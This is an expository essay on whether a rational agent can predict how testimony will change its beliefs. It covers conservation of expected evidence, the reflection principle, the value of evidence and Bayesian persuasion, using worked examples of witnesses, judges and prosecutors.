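# Can a rational agent predict how testimony will change its beliefs?

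## Credences, testimony, and why the expected change is zero

Bayesian epistemology is a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to work out how a rational person should revise beliefs. Much of what people believe comes from testimony, meaning what they are told by others, such as witnesses, doctors, newspapers and friends. A listener often has a fair idea beforehand of what she will hear. Can she also predict how it will change her beliefs, and if so, why hasn't she changed them already?

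It is a theorem of probability theory that, on certain assumptions, a rational agent's present confidence in a claim equals the average of the confidences she expects to have after the evidence comes in. She may expect to change her mind, but she can't expect to end up, on average, more or less confident than she is now. The theorem is easy to prove, but it is also easy to read too much into it.

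### Degrees of confidence and how they change

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose a traveller reaches a station late at night and wonders whether the last train has gone. Her credence that it has gone is 0.25, and she is about to ask a porter on the platform.

Her credence before he answers is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. The standard rule for updating is conditionalization. When she learns some evidence and nothing else, her new credence in a claim should equal her prior credence in that claim on the supposition of that evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, the posterior is P(H | E), "the probability of H given E", which is P(H and E) divided by P(E).

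To apply the rule, she needs to estimate how reliable the porter is. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 chance he will say the train has gone if it has, and a 0.2 chance he will say so if it hasn't, because he might be mistaken. Dividing 0.9 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which means he is 4.5 times as likely to say "it's gone" if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves her credence unchanged.

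The calculation is quickest with odds. A credence of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 3, or 3 to 2, which is a credence of 0.6. If the porter instead says the train hasn't gone, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or one eighth. The odds fall to 1 to 24, and her credence to 0.04.

### What a listener learns from testimony

When a porter tells a traveller that her train has gone, she learns only that this porter gave this answer to this question. If she learned that the train had gone, her credence that it had would go straight to 1. Whether she should believe him depends on what else might have led him to say it.

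The same words can therefore be strong evidence from one speaker and nearly worthless from another. Suppose that a taxi driver hoping for a fare, rather than the porter, tells the traveller "it's gone". She thinks he would say this with probability 0.95 if the train had left and 0.9 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so without being stubborn, she raises her credence only from 0.25 to about 0.26. A shrug or a refusal to answer works in the same way, since its probability may also depend on whether the claim is true.

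### The proof, and who found it

Let H be the claim that the train has gone, and E the event that the porter says so. Assume that he will say either that it has gone or that it hasn't.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

P(H) = the expected posterior

The first line holds because, if the train has gone, the porter either says so or doesn't. The second, which textbooks call the law of total probability, rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. Both are arithmetic, and only the third line is about the agent. Because she will conditionalize, P(H | E) is the credence she will have if he says "gone", and P(H | not-E) is the credence she will have if he doesn't. The right-hand side of the second line is therefore the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

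In the porter's case, the chance that he says "gone" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.375. Her expected posterior is therefore 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.04, or 0.25, which is the credence she started with. The expected shift, the average change over everything the speaker might say, is zero. The argument also works when there are more than two possible answers. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) gives a version for any finite list of possible results, and then a general one that covers infinitely many.

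People in several fields arrived at the result separately. In statistics, Wagenmakers's *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* credits it to Michael Goldstein's 1983 article "The Prevision of a Prevision" ("prevision" is an older word for expectation). In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) notes that he proposed a closely related principle in 1978, and he finds the idea almost explicit in Bruno de Finetti's work of the 1930s.

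Economists and probability theorists call this the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value, like a gambler's fortune in a run of fair bets. Huttegger notes the connection to finance, where the fundamental theorem of asset pricing makes a similar idea exact. Intuitively, if traders could foresee that a price would rise on average by more than the ordinary return for holding the asset, they would buy now, and the price would already be higher.

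The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from Yudkowsky's (2007) essay of that title, which opens with the witch trials of the seventeenth century. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, because they believed witches took care to appear virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof.

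No one who conditionalizes can do what the accusers did. The possible changes in credence, weighted by their probabilities, have to sum to zero, so if one outcome would raise the credence, some other outcome must lower it. An accuser who holds that a good life is evidence of witchcraft must also hold that a wicked life is evidence of innocence. Spee could see the trick because he heard many cases and so saw every branch of the argument, while someone who attends a single trial hears only one branch.

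Yudkowsky writes, "You can only ever seek evidence to test a theory, not to confirm it." A conditionalizing agent has no grounds to expect that any choice of experiment, or of whom to ask, will raise its confidence on average. This holds at every step of a long inquiry. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies it to a patient's estimated risk of disease as test results come in. Once the doctor has properly accounted for a result, the estimate has no systematic tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Similarly, a listener who has updated on one alarming remark has no more reason than before to expect the next remark to increase their alarm on average.

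### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm that looks very much like the theorem. Under his reflection principle, an agent's credence in a claim, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be r, should itself be r:

P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r

If the traveller found out now that in ten minutes she would be 0.6 confident that the train had gone, and found out nothing else, she should be 0.6 confident already. Spohn, following Haim Gaifman, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Her present credence, P(H), should therefore equal the average of her possible later credences, with each value r weighted by its probability.

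The reflection principle is stronger than the averaging condition. Suppose the traveller believes that a hypnotist will toss a fair coin and leave her with a credence of 0.5 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The average is 0.25, which is her present credence, so the expected shift is zero. But her credence conditional on soon being at 0.5 should still be 0.25, because the coin has nothing to do with trains. She meets the averaging condition but reasonably violates reflection. So a zero expected shift does not show that a change of mind is a response to evidence.

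The theorem and the principle also apply to different agents. The theorem concerns an agent who is sure that she will conditionalize. Reflection, as van Fraassen stated it, is a requirement on any agent, however her later credence comes about, even if she cannot list what she might learn. Huttegger discusses an agent who is simply going to think about a topic for a while. She has no list of possible messages, but she can still ask whether she trusts the credence she will end up with.

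Van Fraassen thought that conditionalization entails reflection. For an agent with perfect knowledge of her own mind, the probability of H is 0.6 given any one of the messages that would bring her credence in H to 0.6, so it is also 0.6 given that one of them will arrive. This argument assumes that she will conditionalize, that she is certain she will, and that she is certain what credence each message would produce. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither principle entails the other, because the links between them rest on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds.

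An agent can satisfy either conditionalization or reflection without satisfying the other. For example, an agent who will in fact conditionalize perfectly might wrongly suspect that someone has drugged her drink, and so not trust her later self. She follows conditionalization but violates reflection. Another agent might trust her later self completely but later reason badly, in which case she satisfies reflection but violates conditionalization.

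Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning, within some suitable model, if and only if a general form of reflection links the two. If that link is missing, positing hidden evidence cannot make the change a case of conditioning. The result shows which patterns of belief are possible for a conditionalizer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to trust beliefs they will form while drunk.

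The usual counterexamples to the claim that reflection binds everyone involve forgetting, drugs and prejudice. Van Fraassen defended reflection with a Dutch book argument, which tries to show that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), replies that the argument works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's credences.

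### Three questions about foreseeing an update

The question "Can I predict how this conversation will change my mind?" has more than one meaning, and answering it as a single question causes a good deal of confusion.

It may mean: is my expected shift anything other than zero? For the traveller the answer is no, by the theorem.

The question may also be whether she knows which way her credence will probably move, and she does. It is more likely to fall than rise, because there is a 0.625 chance that the porter says the train hasn't gone. The fall would be 0.21 and the rise 0.35, and the larger size of the rise exactly makes up for its lower probability. Her expected change is therefore zero, as it has to be, even though she can predict the likely direction. The usual slogan, that anyone who can see where her beliefs are heading should go there at once, is right only about the average.

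The question may also be whether someone else can predict my update. Often they can, and they can expect it to go in a particular direction on average. Suppose the stationmaster watched the last train leave and shares the traveller's opinion of the porter. He thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the porter's answer will raise her credence that the train has left to 0.6, and a 0.1 chance that it will lower it to 0.04. He therefore expects her credence to be 0.544 on average, more than double where it began. Had he known that the train was still to come, he would have expected 0.152. The traveller doesn't know which forecast is right, so she weights them by 0.25 and 0.75, her credences that the train has left and that it hasn't. The result is 0.25, the credence she started with.

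Wagenmakers analyzes a similar case with two rival statistical models that start out equally probable. If the first model is true, its expected posterior is 0.60. If the second model is true, the first model's expected posterior must be 0.40, because the overall average has to stay at 0.50. More generally, someone who knows that a claim is true, and who agrees with the listener about how likely each message is if the claim is true and if it is false, can never expect evidence to lower the listener's credence in the claim on average.

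The speaker is usually best placed to forecast a listener's update, because he may already know what he is going to say. If the porter has decided to say "gone" and knows how reliable the traveller thinks he is, he can predict her posterior exactly. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only what she can expect given what she knows.

### What the theorem assumes

Four assumptions went into the proof, some of them quietly.

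1. The agent will conditionalize, and is sure that she will. This is a substantive assumption about a person and does not follow from the laws of probability. Troffaes and Goldstein stress that nothing in the formalism forces someone's actual later opinions to match the conditional bets she would accept today, and that she is always free to think again about evidence she already has. Some philosophers prefer to read the theorem as being about the credences an agent now plans to adopt, in which case it holds of the plan even if she later fails to carry it out.

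2. She knows what she might learn. She has a complete list of the possible messages, exactly one of which will arrive, and a probability for each. Huttegger makes the requirement explicit: the agent does not update on information that she cannot currently express. A remark that introduces an idea she has never had falls outside the list.

3. She can tell what she has learned. When the message arrives she knows which one it was and what it supports. Ambiguous evidence, which leaves a rational person unsure how confident it is rational to be, puts this in doubt.

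4. She loses no information along the way. If she forgets part of what she knew, her later credence rests on less than her present one does, and she has no reason to treat it as the better-informed of the two.

Real agents meet these conditions only roughly. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* calls the martingale property an idealization even for medical risk models, because working models' estimates are not exact conditional probabilities.

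The listener's expected shift in credence is zero even if the speaker lies or picks out true facts for their effect, as long as the probabilities she gives to his possible messages already allow for this.

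## A witness who will probably confirm what you already believe

A van and a taxi have collided at a junction. An insurance investigator is 0.8 confident that the van went through a red light, and he is about to phone a woman who was waiting at the bus stop. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of reporting the light correctly, whatever colour it was. She has no stake in the matter and will tell him what she thinks she saw.

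She will say "red" if the light was red and she got it right, or if it was green and she got it wrong. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If she says "red", his odds that the light was red rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.973. There is a 0.26 chance that she says "green", and then his credence that it was red drops to about 0.308.

So he can be fairly sure that the call will make him more confident. As with the traveller and the porter, his expected shift is still zero, because 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 comes to 0.8, his current confidence. If he raised his confidence to 0.97 before phoning, he would be ignoring the roughly one-in-four chance that she says "green".

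### When you can tell which way you will move

When a witness is equally reliable either way, there is a simple formula for the chance that she says "red". If p is his credence and r is her reliability, it is

P("red") = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(r − 1/2)

His belief is equally likely to move up or down only if he starts at 0.5. (If r is 0.5, she is guessing and his belief doesn't move at all.) The further he starts from 0.5, and the more reliable the witness, the easier it is to predict the direction. Demski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, notes that the usual slogan holds exactly when you start at 50-50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

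Demski's extreme case is a universal law, which a single counterexample would refute. Suppose an agent is 0.95 confident that all swans are white, and thinks that if the law is false, each new swan has a 0.1 chance of being another colour. The chance that the next swan is white is then 0.995, and seeing it would raise her credence in the law by about 0.005. She is therefore more confident that her credence will rise than that the law is true. There is also a 0.005 chance that the next swan is another colour, which would reduce her credence from 0.95 to 0.

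People should often expect to move towards whatever they already think likely, but there are exceptions. Suppose the investigator, instead of phoning anyone, puts up a notice asking people to ring if they saw the van run the light. If it did, there is a 0.3 chance that somebody rings, and if it didn't, nobody will. A call would raise his credence in "red" from 0.8 to 1. But there is a 0.76 chance that nobody rings, which would lower it to 0.74, so he will probably lose a little confidence in something he thinks is true. As Demski puts it, "'Yes' only requires the possibility of silence." The notice can give him strong evidence for "red" even though nobody would ever ring to say "green".

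*Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (Carlsmith 2023) gives an example credited to Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is a 0.8 chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. If there is one, she thinks it has a 0.1 chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 0.08. She will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and her credence will then rise to 0.10. So she can predict that she will probably become more worried about dying, even though she will still think it unlikely.

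The example depends on what she can find out and when. If she could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, hearing nothing would reassure her. Carlsmith thinks evidence usually arrives early like this, so in most situations people should expect to gradually become more confident in what they now believe.

### Steady drift and the random walk

Forecasts on questions with deadlines drift in one direction for long periods. For example, if a volcano has a 0.05 chance of erupting in any given month, a forecaster's first estimate of the chance that it will erupt within a year should be 0.46. After one quiet month her estimate should be 0.43, and after six quiet months 0.26. Each month she can be 95% sure that her estimate is about to fall slightly, with a 5% chance that it jumps to 1.

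Her forecast of 0.46 was right at the start, even though someone looking back after a quiet year would see a long decline in her forecasts and might think she had been slow to catch on. If she had said 0.1 to get ahead of the decline, she would have given a probability of 0.1 to something that happens 46% of the time.

In a Facebook post, Yudkowsky suggested that a good Bayesian's beliefs shouldn't look like this. He described slightly better Bayesians as people who spend their lives watching others update slowly in predictable directions, toward views they themselves reached years earlier, while their own beliefs take "a random epistemic walk". If he only means that a rational agent expects no change in its credence on average, he is restating the theorem. But a symmetric random walk is equally likely to go up or down by the same amount, and few rational credences behave like that; a credence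 of 0.97, for example, can fall by 0.05 but can't rise by 0.05.

The investigator's case can test the stronger claim. Suppose three people were at the bus stop, each 0.9 reliable, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three say "red" is 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³, or 0.58. The investigator's credence will therefore more likely than not rise three times in a row, from 0.8 to 0.973, then 0.997, then 0.9997. A symmetric random walk would have only a one in eight chance of three straight rises. A bystander could predict each rise in advance, even though the investigator is reasoning correctly.

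Some people do update too slowly. If he went only half as far as he should, he would stop at 0.89 after the first "red", and his climb would look much the same. A steady drift is therefore some evidence that a person updates too slowly, but not very strong evidence. It takes many cases to tell the difference, which is why statistical tests for predictable updating need long records. With enough cases, you would find that claims he put at 0.89 after a witness like this one turned out to be true 97% of the time.

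If the crowd keeps moving towards you, that also doesn't prove much. Suppose ten events each have a 0.9 chance of happening, the consensus forecast for each is 0.9, and nine of them happen. A forecaster who said 0.99 every time will see the consensus move towards her nine times out of ten. But her Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.098, worse than the consensus's 0.090, because the one miss raises her score by more than the nine hits lower it.

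### How much more confident could you become?

Although the theorem leaves the direction open, it does put a limit on large rises. Call the present credence p, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least x times as high. The later credence averages p. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least q × xp. So

p ≥ q × xp, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

If you are rational, you think there is at most a 1/2 chance that your credence will double, and at most a 1/10 chance that it will go up tenfold. The limit also holds for your credence doubling at any point, however long you keep listening. This is because you could plan to stop listening the first time it doubles. A stopping rule that uses only what you have already heard can't change your expected credence, so the same calculation applies.

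The investigator's credence that the light was green is 0.2. If the witness says "green", it rises to 0.69, about 3.5 times as high. The chance of a rise that large can be at most 1/3.5, or about 0.29. The actual chance is 0.26, which is below the limit because the investigator would still have a little credence in green if the witness said "red".

Carlsmith applies the limit to people who think it very unlikely that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives it a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. Likewise, someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that she will ever drop to 99%.

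In one of Carlsmith's examples about expert testimony, a sceptic says her probability will stay below one in a thousand until the argument appears in a journal like *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and that it would raise her probability above 1%, then her probability should already be above one in a thousand. Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own numbers. He had once put 5% on catastrophe by 2070 and 65% on the relevant AI systems arriving by then. This implied that he would be only about 8% confident of catastrophe once the systems existed, but he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that.

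I don't think this shows that anyone whose credence has shot up was being irrational, though.

A rise in credence that had a one-in-ten chance will happen one time in ten. Carlsmith says that someone who finds that her old credence was silly should change it rather than defend it to stay consistent. The limit also applies only to people who trust their later credences. He gives the example of a nervous flyer who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but has no reason to start worrying now.

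### When you aren't sure how far to trust the witness

So far the investigator has treated the witness's 0.9 chance of being right as fixed. More realistically, he doesn't know whether she was paying attention. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that she was watching the lights, in which case she is always right. Otherwise she was looking at her phone and will guess, with "red" and "green" equally likely. Her overall chance of being right is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, so all the figures for the light stay the same. But he now also learns something about her from her answer.

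If she says "red", his credence that she was watching rises from 0.8 to 0.86. If she says "green", it falls to 0.62. Hearing "green" therefore makes him less confident in both his theory and the witness. The expected change in his trust in her is also zero, because the theorem applies to claims about witnesses as well as claims about traffic lights.

The change in trust affects how much he should believe her next answer. For an unrelated question about the accident, he should treat her as 93% reliable if she said "red" and 81% reliable if she said "green".

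A less plausible report has a larger effect. Suppose that at the start of the call he had instead asked her whether the van's driver was asleep, which he thinks has a 0.01 chance of being true. If she had said yes, his credence that the driver was asleep would have risen from 0.01 to 0.083, while his credence that she was watching would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.074. He can consistently believe the claim more and trust the witness less, because a yes from her would very probably be a guess.

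The result depends on how likely someone who hadn't been watching would be to say that the driver was asleep. If that probability were only 1%, the same answer would raise his credence that the driver was asleep to 0.80 and leave his trust in her unchanged. An odd detail can be very good evidence if hardly anyone would guess it.

In the first version, where a guesser is equally likely to give either answer, an answer raises his trust in the witness if and only if he already thought it more likely true than false. So the same answer can raise one person's trust and lower another's. If a colleague is only 0.3 confident that the light was red, hearing the witness say "red" lowers the colleague's credence that the witness was watching from 0.8 to 0.71, while it raises his.

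Arguments raise the same problem as eyewitness reports. Writing on Econlib in 2019, the economist Bryan Caplan advised readers to ask whether an article for a claim is stronger or weaker than they expected. Caplan thinks you should become less confident of a claim if a brilliant friend defends it badly, since even your friend couldn't do better. One reader replied that a mediocre argument from a brilliant person should raise your opinion of the claim and lower your opinion of the person.

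Either of them could be right, depending on what you have already taken into account. Learning that a brilliant friend believes something is a reason to believe it. Once you have updated on that, hearing a poor argument from the friend can lower your confidence again, possibly to below where it started. But it should do so only if people's arguments are a good guide to the best case they could make. Another reader pointed out that this is rarely true, especially on social media.

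### Testimony that you already know you will hear

If the investigator is certain what the witness will say, perhaps because he read her signed statement last night and has no doubt that she will repeat it, then P("red") is 1. P(red light and "red") is therefore the same as P(red light), and hearing her should leave his credence unchanged. He already took her testimony into account when he read the statement.

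Near-certainty about what she will say has nearly the same effect as certainty. If he is 0.8 confident of a red light and 0.99 confident that she will say "red", hearing her say it can't raise his confidence in a red light above 0.8 divided by 0.99, or about 0.81.

People sometimes change their beliefs after hearing words they fully expected. They may not have been certain after all, or they may have learned something besides the words, such as how long the witness hesitated. Or they may not have thought through what they already knew. Carlsmith describes a case of this last kind. When he saw a paper in which 25 AI agents lived together in a simulated town, he felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself. But a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to someone building such a thing, and he concluded that his gut reaction was a mistake.

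### Why make the call at all?

The investigator may have reason to phone even if he expects to end up, on average, exactly where he started. In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before you choose never has a lower expected payoff than choosing straight away. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects what its own evidence supports.

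Suppose the investigator's company can sue the van's owner. If it sues, it gains 1 if the light was red and loses 2 if it was green. If it doesn't sue, it gets 0. At a credence of 0.8 that the light was red, the expected value of suing is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so without the call he should sue. The table splits the 0.4 according to what the witness would say, with each payoff already multiplied by its probability.

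| | She says "red" | She says "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | 0.68 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If he chooses before the call, he has to take one whole row, and the better row is worth 0.40. If he chooses after it, he can take the best entry in each column by suing if she says "red" and dropping the case if she says "green", which is worth 0.68. The call is therefore worth 0.28 to him, which equals the loss it lets him avoid.

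The general proof works in the same way. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out with any number of acts j and results k. Let f(j, k) be the entry for act j under result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of choosing after the evidence comes in, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Picking the best entry in every column gives you at least as much as picking the single best row.

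Asking a witness helps you only if some answer would change your choice. If losing the case cost the company 0.4 instead of 2, the investigator should sue at any credence above 0.286. Even if the witness said "green", his credence would be 0.308. He would sue whatever she said, so the call would be worth nothing even though it would change his credence a great deal.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a more general version of the proof that shows how the result fits with a zero expected shift. At a credence of c, the investigator's best option is worth 0 or 3c − 2, whichever is greater. The graph of this value is flat until c reaches 2/3 and then slopes upwards. Because of that bend, spreading his credence out around 0.8 can raise the average payoff while the average credence stays the same. The argument doesn't require a list of possible messages, only that he regards his later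 credence as the result of learning something, in the sense of van Fraassen's reflection principle.

Skyrms lists other assumptions of the theorem. The agent must be sure that he will conditionalize and then choose the best act, which rules out a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and picks the worst one. Getting the evidence also mustn't affect the things he cares about. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it and so uses it up.

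The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone, and an open box holds another thousand. She offers you a peek inside the closed box. An evidential decision theorist will refuse, because he knows he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

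Good wasn't the first to prove the result. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage published one in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

Another answer to Ayer doesn't mention bets. *The principle of predicted improvement* contains a proof by Mark Sellke that you should expect relevant evidence to raise the probability you give to whichever hypothesis is true. Before the call, the investigator has a 0.8 chance of giving the truth a probability of 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of giving it 0.2, for an average of 0.68. (The match with the payoff above is a coincidence.) After the call, the average will be 0.85. He can't say whether the probability of "red" or "green" will rise, so his expected shift in each is zero, but he can expect to be closer to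 the truth.

### What other people can predict about you

A person who already knows the colour of the light can forecast the investigator's update, as the stationmaster could forecast the traveller's. If the light was red, she expects the call to raise his credence that it was red from 0.8 to 0.91 on average. If it was green, she expects the call to lower that credence to 0.37 on average. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that someone who knows the truth never expects evidence to lower your credence in it on average, however many hypotheses there are. They found the result in a 1965 article by Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

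Even so, someone who knows the truth may have to predict that your next piece of evidence will probably mislead you. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice is 0.1 confident that a die is loaded so that it lands on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If it is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her first throw isn't a five, which would lower her credence to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118. Her average credence after the throw would be 0.1006, slightly closer to the truth than before, even though the throw will probably move her further from it.

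They also prove that if the light was red, there is at most about a 5% chance that the investigator's credence that it was red will ever fall below 0.01, however many honest witnesses he speaks to.

If you look only at claims that turned out to be true, you will find an upward drift even in a symmetric random walk, which is another reason to be careful about drifts you notice in hindsight. A comment on *The principle of predicted improvement* gives the example of a credence that moves up or down by 0.01 with equal chances until it reaches 0 or 1. For someone who knows it will end at 1, the chance of an upward step from 0.10 is 0.55.

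Most people who try to predict your beliefs have a different opinion from yours but don't know the truth. The colleague who is at 0.3 thinks there is only a 0.34 chance that the witness will say "red", so she expects the investigator's credence to fall from 0.8 to 0.53 on average. The investigator expects hers to rise from 0.3 to 0.60. Each expects the call to move the other's credence part of the way toward their own.

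Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when a claim is either true or false, and two people agree about how reliable the evidence is, each expects it to bring the other's credence closer to her own prior, and expects better evidence to bring it closer still. With a witness who was right only 60% of the time, the colleague would expect the investigator's credence to fall only to 0.79. With a perfect witness, she would expect it to fall to 0.3. With more than two possibilities, the theorem needs extra conditions on the priors and the evidence.

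Both also expect to disagree less. They are 0.5 apart now. The colleague expects a gap of 0.23 after the call, and the investigator expects a gap of 0.20. Kartik and colleagues apply the idea to people who can mislead others, though doing so harms them somewhat. Such a person knows the truth, so she expects independent evidence to undo part of any false impression she creates. The better that evidence is, the less she gains by lying.

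The colleague can tell the investigator that her probability is 0.3 and that she expects his to be 0.53 after the call, and he can accept that this is what she should expect. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, shows that they couldn't have this conversation if they had started from the same prior and differed only in what they had seen since, because neither could reliably tell the other whether the listener's future probability would be above or below the speaker's current one.

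His proof uses the idea of common knowledge, which is what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on. Let X be the investigator's credence, Y his colleague's later credence, and Z what he now expects Y to be. X, Y and Z have the same average over all the situations compatible with the two people's common knowledge, weighted by the shared prior, because each is itself an average of the truth values of one claim. So Z − X averages zero. If it were common knowledge that Z is never less than X, then Z − X would never be negative in these situations, so it would have to be zero in all of them.

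He may still privately foresee a disagreement, for example if he knows that she is about to read a misleading report. But if he tells her that he expects her to end up less confident than he is now, she will take that into account when she reads the report. The result holds even if she learns other things in the meantime.

People often make such announcements, as when they begin a sentence with "You'll think I'm wrong about this, but". If Hanson's theorem doesn't apply to them, it may be because they aren't perfectly rational or because they have different priors. In a later paper, *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks what rational people with different priors would have to believe about where those priors came from. Each would have to think that his own prior would have been different only if the relevant chances had been different, while the variation in other people's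 priors had nothing to do with those chances. If the investigator and his colleague agreed closely enough about how they had each come by their priors, they would have to have the same priors.

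## A prosecutor who chooses which investigation the judge sees

Unlike the witness at the bus stop, who had no stake in the insurance claim, a prosecutor has a stake in the verdict. He also decides which tests to order and which experts to question. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that he can use that control to get more convictions, even from a judge who updates perfectly and knows exactly what the prosecutor is trying to do.

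In their example, the judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and thinks wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation, the judge sees his choice, and the law requires him to report the full result.

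If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because her credence in guilt is 0.3 and she needs at least 0.5 to convict. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the people it flags are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's credence to exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

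She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Her average credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3, which is where it started. (The example assumes that she convicts when the two verdicts look equally good to her. If she didn't, he could flag 29 innocent people instead of 30 and get 59 convictions.)

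No other investigation could get him more than 60 convictions out of 100. The same limit that applied to the insurance investigator applies here: a credence of 0.3 has at most a 0.3/0.5, or 60%, chance of ever reaching 0.5. The prosecutor reaches this limit because the judge's credence drops to zero whenever it doesn't reach 0.5.

### Choosing the best spread of credences

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the zero expected shift is the only restriction that the judge's rationality places on the prosecutor. He can pick any set of posteriors, with any probabilities, as long as they average to the prior, and some investigation will produce them. To find it, he runs Bayes' rule backwards:

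P(result | guilty) = (posterior after that result) × P(result) / prior

Suppose he wanted her probability of guilt to end up at 0.6 a quarter of the time and at 0.2 the rest of the time, which averages to 0.3. He would need a test that flags half of the guilty (0.6 × 0.25 / 0.3) and 1 in 7 of the innocent (0.4 × 0.25 / 0.7). This test would get him only 25 convictions. It makes her more confident than she needs to be when she convicts, and it leaves her with some suspicion of the people she acquits, which doesn't help him.

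A graph with the judge's credence along the bottom and the prosecutor's payoff up the side shows how to find the best spread. The payoff is 0 until her credence reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. If a straight line joins a point on the graph to the left of 0.3 with one to the right, the line's height at 0.3 is his average payoff from an investigation that leads to those two credences. For credences of 0.2 and 0.6, that height is 0.25. The highest such line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the jump, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

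If you do this for every prior, you get the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never goes below the graph and never bends upwards. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, and then it is flat. The prosecutor gains from investigating wherever the envelope is above the graph. With a prior of 0.1 he can get 20 convictions out of 100, and with a prior of 0.45 he can get 90. If the prior is 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without an investigation, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from one.

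The insurance investigator's payoff graph only bent upwards, so spreading out his credence could never lower his expected payoff. A speaker's graph can bend either way, so depending on its shape, he may want to reveal everything, nothing, or something in between.

The method is older than the courtroom example. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked on it in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One worry at the time was that the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from the way Americans negotiated.

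### Steering actions without shifting the average belief

The investigation raises the expected number of convictions from 0 to 60, even though the expected change in the judge's credence is zero. Her verdict depends only on whether her credence reaches a threshold. She already acquits at 0.3, so a fall to 0 doesn't change her verdict, but a rise to 0.5 leads her to convict.

Suppose the judge instead awarded damages in proportion to her credence, so that a credence of 0.3 led to an award of 30% of the claim. The expected award would then be 30% of the claim under any investigation, so a claimant's lawyer could not raise it by designing the investigation cleverly. But many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to convict, buy, vote or have an operation. For these, a rational listener can know in advance that a speaker will probably change her decision, even though she expects her credence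 to stay the same on average.

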